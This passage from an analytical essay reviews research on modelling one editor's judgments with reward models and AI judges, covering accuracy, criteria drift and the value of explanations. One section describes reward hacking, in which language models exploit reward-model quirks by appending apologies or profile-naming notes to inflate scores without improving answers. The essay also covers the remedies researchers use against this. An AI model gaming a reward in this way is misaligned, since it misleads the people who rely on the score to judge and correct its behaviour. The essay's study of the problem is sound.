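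*Beyond Correctness* also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning. The best had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent in English, which the paper reports as the figure for the whole type, and 73.3 per cent in Chinese. The other two scored between 50 and 63 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before answering, scored 48.1 per cent as a judge in English. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the best model's accuracy.

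Some models' accuracy also varied widely between genres, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on superficial habits. This evidence is thin in the smallest categories. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs. A model guessing at random would get at most two or at least nine of them right about 7 per cent of the time. The results for English scripts are more suggestive. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50 per cent on them, so the judges may share a taste that the annotators did not have. But this category seems to have had only 23 pairs.

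The benchmark may not have entirely removed differences in length within pairs either. In English, the lengths of the chosen texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones. If the two texts in each pair had been close in length, the two groups would have varied about equally.

These reward models were trained on many people's judgments and tested against a panel's. A model could agree perfectly with the panel and still be wrong about each member's unusual opinions. A more personal test could use the annotators' separate scores, training a model on one annotator's scores and testing it on texts where the other two outvoted that annotator.

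Real editorial decisions show a similar divide between correctness and merit. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o rated papers from two series of finance meetings in 2024. Papers it rated one standard deviation higher were 44 per cent more likely to be published in one of the top three finance journals within two years. Its ratings of correctness and exposition accounted for all of this association, and its ratings of originality and significance added nothing, even when it was instructed to weigh importance. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows that a model can predict editors' decisions while missing the quality the editors say they decide on.

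Writing the criterion into the prompt may not make a model apply it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers kept a health conversation and its answer fixed but reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8 per cent of cases when the language model Gemma had written the answers, and 32.2 per cent when Llama had. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small language model wrote them, though the researchers checked them by hand. The publisher could run the same test on a written profile of the editor. If the profile changes from "wants the best objection answered" to "wants objections left out" and the predictions stay the same, the model isn't using that line.

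### Recognising the author

A model that still works in a new genre seems to have learned more than the wording of its training texts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *PersRM-R1* about a reward model that needs only one example of a person's writing. They trained it on news articles, emails and essays, then tested it on blogs, interview transcripts and chat logs. It got 92.3 per cent of the test cases right, and they conclude that it had learned "the underlying principles of personal preference".

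The conclusion depends on what the study counts as a preference, which is closeness to a person's style rather than a judgment anyone made. The model is given a text by the person and two other texts, and has to give the higher score to the one closer to the person's style. The correct answer is either another text by the same person or a copy of the example with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The wrong answer is by another author, or by a language model that was either imitating the person or writing something loosely related to the topic.

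The task is therefore to recognise an author. A near-copy is easy to recognise from the words it shares with the original, and an off-topic text is easy to reject. Success in the harder cases shows that people's writing habits carry over from essays to chat logs, but it is weak evidence of what those people would accept from someone else. The magazine's editor, for example, may write long, digressive essays but cut every digression from other people's.

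Comparisons with other models also weaken the claim that the training taught something special. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 93.7 per cent on the new genres without this training. The training did help Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which had scored 72.4 per cent before it. The 439 test pairs came from only three authors, so the result might differ with other authors.

Li and colleagues give one example that goes beyond vocabulary to how someone argues. Asked whether gender discrimination was still a problem in the United States, one author built his whole answer around his experience as a male secretary. The trained model identified "Argumentation Grounded in Personal Narrative" as the mark of his style. An editor could well judge essays by this feature, but the study doesn't test whether this author looks for it in other people's essays.

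### Learning from a whole field's verdicts

Two projects tested a judge on new subjects and later years using real verdicts, though these came from whole research communities. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict from titles, abstracts and dates which of two papers would get more citations. They made 720,341 pairs, matched by subfield and approximate date so a model couldn't succeed by favouring older papers or popular fields. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the papers in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of their larger Qwen3 model before and after training.

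| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same fields and years as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints, a field absent from training | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The judgment held up well over one year. Accuracy still rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent on papers from September to December 2025, which the model can't have been remembering because they came out after the original model's release. Subject mattered more. Training on all fields had raised accuracy in physics by 16.8 points, while training on computer science alone raised it by 6.5. Part of that difference may be because the computer science set had only about a tenth as many pairs. The gain in biology amounts to about nine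 of 160 pairs. The high score on peer reviews is partly due to easy pairs, because Tong and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings.

They also tested whether fame, institution or topic could explain the improvement. For 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield, so fame and institution could hardly decide the answer. For another 245 pairs, a program had found the two abstracts close in topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points in both tests. But they did not reword the abstracts in any of their tests. Authors who expect their paper to matter may write more confidently about it, and a model could learn to recognise that confidence in any field and any year.

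To limit differences in wording, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned published articles into short research pitches in a standard format. The pitches kept the question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Models then learned to predict which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to. On pitches from articles published after June 2025, the best model was right 59.2 per cent of the time in management and 69.5 per cent in economics, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Across eight fields, the best results ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

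In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also judged the pitches. Their majority verdict was right 41.6 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The models had an advantage because they had been trained on thousands of past decisions in the same format, while the experts had to guess a journal's tier from a summary without methods or results.

Surface cues could explain the models' success even though the same models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues argue that the earlier scores rule this out. But before fine-tuning, a model may detect that a pitch is about leadership, or that it contains a promise to "challenge" a theory, without having learned which tier such pitches usually come from, and fine-tuning could supply that link.

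Their compression test is better evidence. They cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea, removing much of the theoretical framing and the language about contributions.

| Fine-tuned model | Full pitch | Short statement | Share of the gain over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 49.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57.5% | 33.3% | 26% |

The smaller model looked slightly better on full pitches, but most of what it had learned depended on the format or the framing, and ordinary test scores didn't show this. The test is a little harsh, since shortening a pitch also removes information a fair judge might want. The shortened pitches also keep their topic, so GPT-4.1 may still have been using it.

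Changing the subject lowered scores more. When Gong and colleagues tested management-trained models on the seven other fields, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9 per cent and the smallest model 32.4 per cent. Leading models with no such training averaged about 32 per cent. Most of what the trained models had learned about good research in management applied only to that field.

In a different test, GPT-4.1 chose the better of two pitches 76.0 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3 per cent afterwards. It could therefore already rank pitches fairly well from general knowledge, but it seems to have lacked information about where the journals set their thresholds.

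The lines between tiers move over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the recent pitches, against 58.3 per cent for the same type trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles had about a quarter less training data, which may explain some of the gap. But it also put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier, as one would expect if the top journals had become more selective.

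A model of one editor can also be tested on shortened texts, or with the author or topic held fixed, if the editor's record has enough cases. The encouraging results are harder to apply here. Tong and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of pairs from dozens of subfields, so a cue that worked in only one subfield would often have failed in training. One editor's record has no such check on a coincidence like the six badly argued essays on diet. The judgments that still hold in a new field are also likely to be mostly opinions the editor shares with others, so the publisher would need to repeat the swap test on new subjects.

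### When the person changes

People also revise their criteria, sometimes while they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), software developers graded a language model's outputs to help set up automatic checks, and reading the outputs led them to change their grading criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Because the criteria depended partly on the outputs being graded, a new model with different outputs could require new grades. The sessions were short, and the researchers leave open whether the criteria would have settled after an hour or two.

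*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar behaviour in subject experts and ordinary users, who altered and added criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were only reacting to those examples. The answer affects how a personal model should be corrected, because the old verdicts are misleading if the editor's standards have changed for good, while the new ones are misleading if the editor is reacting to a bad week of submissions.

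People's criteria can change without improving. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers in several rounds. They mostly read the answers literally in the first round. In the second, they paid more attention to references but had no consistent way of judging them, and tended to trust answers that listed more. If adding references alone would have changed their verdicts, then the number of references was one of their criteria in that round, even though few of them would have defended it. A model trained on those verdicts should learn that criterion, but it would then mispredict the same people's verdicts once they started checking the references.

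None of these studies followed one editor for years, so they don't show how fast an experienced person's criteria change. The publisher can learn something about this from the existing record by testing the model on the latest 20 decisions instead of a random 20. A random sample has the same mix of old and new verdicts as the training set, which hides any drift.

Slipping old submissions, half accepted and half rejected, back into the editor's pile would also help. Random inconsistency should change verdicts in both directions. If six verdicts change, all from accept to reject, the editor has probably become stricter, because chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3 per cent of the time. A new cut-off would then fix much of the problem. If the changed verdicts all involve one kind of essay, the editor may have adopted a new criterion, and the model needs new training data.

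### Writing to please a fixed score

Gu and colleagues also used their personal scores to train idea generators. A publisher might likewise use the editor's score to train a language model, or just to choose among drafts, and small errors in the score would then matter much more.

Suppose a draft's score is its true quality, as the editor sees it, plus a random error. Both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error. The error averages zero across all drafts, but a program that keeps the highest-scoring draft tends to pick one with a positive error. On average, a fifth of the winner's score is error, because the error contributes 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25.

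| Drafts to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

The overestimate grows with the number of drafts, though quality still improves. But quality may stop improving when the error follows a pattern that a writer can exploit. Suppose the score also adds 0.1 point per reference, because well-sourced submissions usually had more references. The essays in the editor's pile had between 5 and 15 references, so this made a difference of at most one point between them. A language model trained to raise the score can add 200 references and gain 20 points, far more than it could gain by improving the essay.

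*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it was trained on, while optimisation concentrates on the texts it scores far too high. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the same failure to a change in the data. The reward model is trained on the writing model's early outputs, but has to score outputs that differ from them more and more as training continues. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits both the damage and the possible improvement.

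*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, summarises the best-known measurements, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. They optimised a language model against one reward model and checked the results with a stronger one that stood in for real preferences. The first reward model's score could keep rising while the second's levelled off or fell, both when they trained the language model and when they only picked the best of many outputs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of how far the language model exploits quirks of the first reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

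Language models can easily exploit a surface cue that a reward model has learned. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising, and the training collapsed.

Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model against a reward model that scored each answer using the user's profile. The language model began ending its answers with a short note that named the user's traits. The note raised the score considerably but hardly improved the answer. The language model they used as a judge also overrated these answers, so an automatic evaluation might have made the training look successful.

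The proposed remedy is a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The language model uses the critique to revise its answer, and training uses both versions. This raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 53 to 64 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 65 to 77 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 picked the winners and agreed fairly well with three human experts, but the users in the profiles were invented, so none of them judged the answers. The comparisons also don't show whether an answer suited its intended user better than it would have suited someone else.

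Tong and colleagues' results leave a similar doubt, because ideas that merely sound important could score well with both their citation judge and the three other language models that compared the ideas. They trained an idea generator against the judge, and the three models preferred its ideas to the original generator's in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. The figure was already 73.0 per cent after training against a judge that had never learned from citations. The three models had the same instruction as the judge, which was to pick the idea that would get more citations.

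Some users' reward models may also be harder to optimise than others. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a separate language model for each user and finds wide differences in difficulty. For the harder reward models, starting from a language model already trained for another user helps. But a method that optimises a reward model more efficiently will also exploit its errors more efficiently, so a higher score doesn't show that the user is happier.

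A common precaution is to train several reward models and average their scores. This cancels errors that differ between models but not errors they share, and models trained on the same hundred verdicts will share any that come from those verdicts, such as a preference for length. Collecting fresh verdicts is a better remedy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work that collected new human feedback each round, which slowed the growth of the gap, although each round helped less than the one before. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reports clear improvements without new verdicts, from retraining the reward model at intervals during optimisation on the old data with new weights.

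Nobody appears to have published this kind of measurement for one real person who judges the outputs as optimisation proceeds. The publisher could do it on a small scale by having the editor judge 30 new essays from the language model after each stage of training, mixed with ordinary submissions, without telling the editor which are which. If the average score keeps rising while the editor accepts fewer of the model's essays, the model is exploiting errors in the score, and the publisher should go back to an earlier version.

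## Does it help to give the model the person's explanations?

Most of the remedies so far call for more or better-chosen verdicts, but the publisher could also ask the editor for reasons. When the editor accepts a long, well-sourced essay, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the editor values sourcing or length, because either preference would predict acceptance. A note such as "the figures all check out, and I can cut it" shows that the editor accepted the essay for its sourcing, not its length.

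How much an editor's notes help depends on how closely the stated reasons match the criteria behind the verdicts. Suppose an editor who judges by sourcing mentions it in 60 per cent of notes, while one who judges by length without realising it mentions sourcing in 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each note that mentions sourcing triples the odds that the editor judges by sourcing, even when the verdict itself doesn't help distinguish the two rules. Five independent notes would multiply the odds by 243, but one editor's notes aren't independent, since someone who is wrong about their own criteria will probably repeat the mistake. And if both editors would mention sourcing equally often, because editors are supposed to care about it, those mentions are no evidence of which rule is in use.

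### Recorded reasoning against verdicts alone

The most direct comparison comes from *PERSONAJUDGE*, which also supplied one of the swap tests described earlier. Its 32 professional annotators made 4,200 judgments about pairs of chatbot answers. Half the judgments were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was more harmless, and annotators could say they had no preference. The interface logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each answer and how they had decided.

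Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. Of these, 40 could serve as examples in the prompt and 60 were for testing. The table gives the average accuracy of four language models from 2024 and 2025. The rows with examples also average over prompts with one, two, four and eight examples. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

| What the prompt contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
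| No examples from the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and recorded reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, logs and reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Adding the reasoning to the verdicts raised accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, but only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. The study's best-known figure, a 9.9-point improvement, is for one model given eight explained examples on the harmlessness task. The baseline was a prompt with no examples, so the figure includes any effect of the verdicts alone.

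The interface logs made predictions worse, with or without the reasoning. The prompt included them as raw events, such as a timestamped mouse movement from one pair of coordinates to another. These events give a language model little basis for inferring what the annotator was thinking, and the long lists may have distracted it from the verdicts. Summaries such as "reread the second answer twice" might work better, but the study didn't test them.

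Even the improved scores are modest. Always predicting a person's own most common answer would score about 50 per cent on harmlessness and 47 per cent on helpfulness. Averaged over all the set-ups with examples, the language models did not reliably beat that. This is probably partly because the researchers balanced the examples between "no preference" and a definite choice wherever they could, so the prompt didn't show how often each person had no preference. People gave that answer in 44 per cent of the harmlessness judgments, but the models predicted it in only 10 to 20 per cent. Stating each person's rate in the prompt might have raised scores as much as the explanations did.

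Explanations also took longer to give than verdicts. A verdict took just under a minute, and the spoken explanation took about five more. An annotator could have judged five more pairs in that time, but doubling the examples from four to eight added only 0.3 points on one task and nothing on the other. For a prompted model, explaining a few verdicts may therefore be a better use of an editor's time than giving more of them. A fine-tuned model can learn from far more examples, so the result might be different.

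### The people who were hardest to copy

Accuracy for individual annotators, averaged over all the set-ups with examples, ranged from 38 to 57 per cent on harmlessness and from 39 to 66 per cent on helpfulness. The models were less accurate for annotators who more often answered "no preference", strongly so on helpfulness (a correlation of −0.89) but only weakly on harmlessness (−0.27). Ten annotators did both tasks, and their tendency to answer "no preference" carried over from one to the other (a correlation of 0.73), but how easy they were to predict did not.

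The models also did worse with people who often disagreed with the other annotators. The correlation between disagreement and model performance was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. A personal model would be most useful for these people, since shared opinion already predicts the others' judgments fairly well.

When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models gave that annotator's answer 36 to 37 per cent of the time, only slightly above the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among three answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* treats this result as evidence of personal learning because a model that always followed the majority would score zero. The models also disagreed with the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did. This is somewhat better evidence, but it could partly reflect pairs that confuse everyone.

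### Sounding like the annotator

A model trained on explanations can learn both how a person writes and how they decide. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They used two datasets, each with four annotators who explained every answer. In one, VariErr, annotators read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the other, annotators scored from −5 to 5 how close two questions were to being paraphrases.

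The annotators had recognisable writing habits. One VariErr annotator often wrote only a few words, such as "irrelevant". Another used words like "could" and "maybe" more than the others. A simple classifier used 20 features of an explanation, including length, punctuation and amount of hedging, to predict which of the four annotators had written it. It was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

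Most of what an explanation contains depends on the sentences it is about. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues turned the sentence pair and the annotator's answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings. If **q** is the embedding of the sentence pair and **e** the embedding of the answer, both scaled to length 1, they calculated

**r** = **e** − (**e** · **q**) **q**

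which removes the part of **e** that points in the same direction as **q**. From a single **r**, a classifier identified the annotator about 57 per cent of the time. When the researchers averaged 50 of them from the same annotator, identification rose to 96 per cent, because leftovers from particular sentences tend to cancel while the annotator's habits add up. The embedding included the verdict as well as the explanation, so the 96 per cent reflects habits of deciding as well as habits of writing. The two can be hard to separate. The annotator who wrote "could" and "maybe" most often was also the one who most often decided that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second.

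Chen and colleagues then trained models to imitate each annotator. They first fine-tuned a separate adapter on each person's verdicts and explanations. The second stage, cross-annotator preference optimisation, used pairs of answers to the same item, one from the target annotator and one from somebody else. For each pair, training reduced

−log σ(β · (g(own) − g(other)))

where g is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since the first stage and β is a fixed number, here 0.1. The model therefore learns to find the target's answer more probable relative to the other person's. In VariErr, the researchers paired only answers with the same verdict, and in the paraphrase data only scores at most one point apart. The contrast was thus almost entirely between two explanations for the same decision.

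The table shows the scores before and after this second stage for two small models. The classifier column gives the average probability that a classifier assigned to the right annotator, based on 20 generated answers pooled. For the last column, another language model matched a single generated answer to the most similar of the four annotators' real answers. Chance is 25 per cent in both columns.

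| Data and model | Same verdict as the annotator | Classifier's probability for the right annotator | Language model picked the right annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3 | 63.8% → 62.7% | 84.5% → 86.7% | 30.0% → 32.8% |
| VariErr, Llama 3.2 | 51.2% → 51.2% | 90.9% → 92.4% | 28.2% → 29.7% |
| Paraphrases, Qwen3 | 45.0% → 45.5% | 92.9% → 96.4% | 51.2% → 56.0% |
| Paraphrases, Llama 3.2 | 45.0% → 46.0% | 96.3% → 98.5% | 51.2% → 53.0% |

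The models became easier to recognise in every case, but their verdicts barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect, since the training pairs mostly held the verdict fixed. It also means that learning how a person justifies decisions did not help the models predict them.

Other results from the same study show a clearer difference between being recognisable as a particular annotator and matching that annotator's verdicts. A single adapter trained on all four VariErr annotators, given only an ID for the one to imitate, produced answers that the classifier could hardly tell apart. The classifier gave the right annotator a probability of 31 per cent with Qwen3 and 26 per cent with Llama. Yet the shared Qwen3 adapter matched people's verdicts about as often as the separate ones did (63.2 against 63.7 per cent), and the shared Llama adapter did so more often (57.5 against 51.2). The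 much larger Qwen3-235B, prompted with a profile and 50 examples, matched 65.5 per cent of verdicts and was far less recognisable than the small fine-tuned models.

Without the rule that paired answers must share a verdict, Qwen3's imitations of VariErr annotators became even more recognisable, but they matched only 57.5 per cent of the annotators' verdicts. Some versions trained this way produced explanations that were slightly more recognisable than the annotators' own, which suggests that the imitations were caricatures.

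On the paraphrase data, separate adapters predicted verdicts better than a shared one, and the gap was clear with Llama (45.0 against 38.5 per cent). The annotators used the scale very differently. One gave low scores to 59 per cent of the pairs, and another gave high scores to 79 per cent. A separate adapter can learn that a person tends to score low or high without learning what that person looks for in a pair of questions.

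Two human raters also judged whether the generated explanations made sense for the annotator they imitated, using 50 VariErr items and all four annotators. The first rater approved 45.5 per cent of the explanations after contrastive training, 43.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 per cent from prompting. The second approved 46, 45.5 and 45 per cent respectively. Both ranked the methods in the same order, but contrastive training beat fine-tuning by only four explanations out of 200 for the first rater and one for the second. The raters were told not to judge only by whether the verdict was right, so their approval is weak evidence about the verdicts themselves.

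Some of the imitation goes beyond vocabulary. One item asked whether "He's a bad lot" implies that the man is dishonest. The annotator had written that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The fine-tuned model produced the objection that the man could also be a good person, which misses the point, while the model with contrastive training reproduced the annotator's distinction. The contrastive model had learned something about how this annotator reasons, but such reasoning was apparently too rare, or too widely shared, to improve its predictions of verdicts overall.

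### A gain that is too large

Another study of the VariErr data reports the opposite result. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) combined a classifier that predicts each annotator's verdict with a model that generates the annotator's explanation. In earlier work, the classifier alone had reached an F1 of 70.5, a score that balances missed labels against false ones. The combined systems reached 92.3 and 93.9, and Sarumi and colleagues attribute the gain to modelling the explanations.

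The classifier could not have learned from the explanations in either version of the design. In one, no training signal passes from the explanation model to the classifier. In the other, the researchers froze the classifier before training the explanation model. The gain in the classifier's predictions probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the earlier study trained or scored its classifier.

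The combined systems also predicted the complete set of labels an annotator gave in about 92 per cent of cases. The VariErr annotators agreed only moderately, and a later check by the same annotators suggested that some of their disagreements were errors. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time would have to predict many of those errors. Chen and colleagues' best result on the same data, with a different split and measure, was about 65 per cent. Training the same classifier with and without the explanations, on the same split, would show whether the explanations help. Sarumi and colleagues warn that their results are only indicative because they had four annotators and a small test set.

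### Do people know their own criteria?

Training on explanations assumes that people can report what their verdicts depend on. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic challenge to this assumption. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

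Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons often don't observe them, but work out a plausible cause from general ideas about why people do things, much as an outsider would. In several experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. A person's stated reasons may therefore be shared opinion. A model trained on an editor's note that an essay "lacked rigour" might learn what editors in general think they care about.

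The replies narrow this conclusion without overturning it. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of the experiments compared groups who had seen different versions of a situation. Each participant saw only one version, so none could notice the difference the researchers measured. Participants' explanations can also match those of outsiders and still reflect self-knowledge, since both may be right. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that accuracy depends on what people report and when. People can report fairly well what they are attending to during a task, or just afterwards. They do worse when someone later asks why they behaved as they did, because answering requires inference. The replay in *PERSONAJUDGE* helps people remember what they looked at, but part of their commentary still consists of reasons given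 after the fact.

Policy capturing allows a more exact test, because it gives a set of fitted weights to compare with the weights people say they use. In their 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that a few cues usually accounted for most of a judge's ratings, but judges tended to overestimate how much weight they gave the minor ones. Experience may not help, since in a small study of stockbrokers by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), the more experienced brokers described their own weights less accurately.

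Part of that mismatch may come from the method. When cues are correlated, as length and sourcing are at the magazine, the fitted weights are uncertain too, and a person who disagrees with them may be right. People may also find it hard to express a preference as a number. Reilly and Doherty (1989), in *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research*, showed people their own fitted weights mixed in with those of others, and far more recognised their own than would have by guessing. The publisher could try this with the editor, mixing the editor's weights with those fitted to several colleagues. An editor who can pick out the right set knows something about how their criteria differ from their colleagues', even if the notes express it badly.

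### Standards that appear in front of a text

Editors may also be unable to state a standard until a text breaks it. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chatbot to answer questions from its articles. Four senior editors attended each workshop, and three attended both. In the first, they discussed what they wanted from the chatbot. They worried about outdated articles and thought the formal tone didn't suit younger readers, but they could not turn their sense of the right tone into instructions a developer could use.

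For the second workshop, each editor revised three real answers from a prototype, which brought out standards of content and structure. One answer about a form of neurodivergence was accurate, but an editor objected that it left out context needed to avoid reinforcing a prejudice. Another answer, to a question about train times, put the history and geography of the stations before the explanation that an encyclopedia's chatbot was the wrong place to ask.

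The researchers then showed the group four answers that they had deliberately made unsuitable, for example by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write like a storyteller or a social media user. The editors agreed that the answers contained the right information, but "the tone is off somehow", as one put it. They rejected direct address, figurative language and any assumption about what the reader knows or feels. They had not mentioned these rules before, although they had discussed style in both workshops. The final document listed five values and twelve rules, and the developers replaced the chatbot's conversational style with an impersonal one in which answers open with a summary.

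In the first workshop, the editors asked for a tone that suited younger readers, but they then turned down several texts written to be accessible and engaging. A model trained only on their general statements would have produced answers they disliked. Their reactions to particular texts were more informative, which fits Ericsson and Simon's argument about timing.

However, the editors may have formed some of these standards during the workshops, like the software developers whose grading criteria changed as they read outputs. The rules also came from a group discussion, so they may not describe any one editor's standards. Enni and colleagues did not test whether the twelve rules predict the editors' verdicts on new answers. For the magazine, the lesson is to collect reasons while the editor judges a submission, and to include some submissions that are wrong in unusual ways.

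### Letting people correct the model

A system can propose an explanation and let the person correct it, instead of asking them to write one from scratch. This is closer to Reilly and Doherty's recognition task than to an open question. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested the idea in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people chose which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices.

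Before the experiments, a language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed these reasons into ten dimensions. For films, the dimensions included humour, action and emotional depth, and for dilemmas, they included privacy and respect for tradition. The method then found the direction in the embeddings that best matched each dimension. This gave every option ten scores and every person ten weights.

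One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups saw three statements about what it implied, for example that the person likes emotionally rich films. One of these groups could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change its strength on a five-step scale. The method then chose the weights θ that minimised

−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large when the weights fit the person's choices poorly, and the second discourages extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ is the average of what the person's feedback implied about each dimension, and μ controls how strongly that feedback affects the result. When μ is zero, the method uses only the choices.

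The results table gives the gain in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions against ten random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback: keep or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback: change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Restricting the model to sensible dimensions helped most, and that requires no explanation from the person. This restriction gives the model a language model's general idea of what people care about. Ten unnamed directions, calculated only from how the options vary, did equally well on films and slightly worse on dilemmas, so the main benefit of the names is that people can read and correct them.

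The corrections added a smaller gain in three of the four comparisons. They helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, as one would expect if they help by ruling out explanations that the choices leave open. In the dilemma experiment, people's statements about themselves were useful evidence, but predictions were best when the system gave this feedback less weight than the live version had.

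People's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. In all four feedback groups, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that took their feedback into account. The preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, and it was strong even in the film group where keeping or removing statements had not improved predictions. Those participants had just approved many of the statements behind the summary, so it may have seemed right because it was familiar. An editor's agreement with a written profile of themselves is similarly weak evidence that the profile is accurate.

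Wojtowicz and colleagues did not swap feedback between participants, so some of the gain may not depend on whose feedback the model received. If nearly everyone confirms that they value moral integrity, the feedback moves everyone's weights in the same direction, and a stranger's feedback might have helped almost as much.

### Two controls for explanations

The first control is to give the model the person's own verdicts with somebody else's explanations. Explanations can improve predictions just by pointing out what is in a text. If the editor writes that an essay cites no sources, the model no longer has to detect this, and a colleague's note saying the same thing would help just as much. *PERSONAJUDGE* came close to this control by replacing the target's predictions with those made for other annotators, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But those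 predictions used the other annotators' verdicts as well as their reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

The publisher would need submissions on which the editor and a colleague reached the same verdict and each wrote a note. One version of the model gets the editor's verdicts with the editor's notes, another gets the same verdicts with the colleague's notes, and a third gets the verdicts alone. All three then predict the editor's decisions on new submissions, including some on which the editor and the colleague disagree. If the colleague's notes help as much as the editor's, the gain comes from better descriptions of the submissions. If the editor's notes help more, they contain something about the editor. The two sets of notes should be similar in length, and researchers could also test notes restated in neutral wording to remove the editor's turns of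 phrase. They could run a similar experiment now on VariErr. In its training data, about 62 per cent of pairs of annotators who judged the same item gave the same verdict, each with their own explanation.

The second control checks whether the model's explanations describe how the model itself decides. This can't be assumed, because the fine-tuned models' reports of their own weights had a correlation of 0.54 with their actual weights. Suppose the model rejects submission 101 with the explanation that the essay ignores the contrary evidence. Someone prepares two new versions, one that adds the contrary evidence and one that only cuts the length. Two readers predict the model's verdict on each version, but only one of them has seen the explanation. Over 40 such versions, if the reader with the explanation gets 34 right and the other gets 24, the explanations are informative about the model.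 If both get about 24, the explanations sound like reasons but don't help predict the model's decisions.

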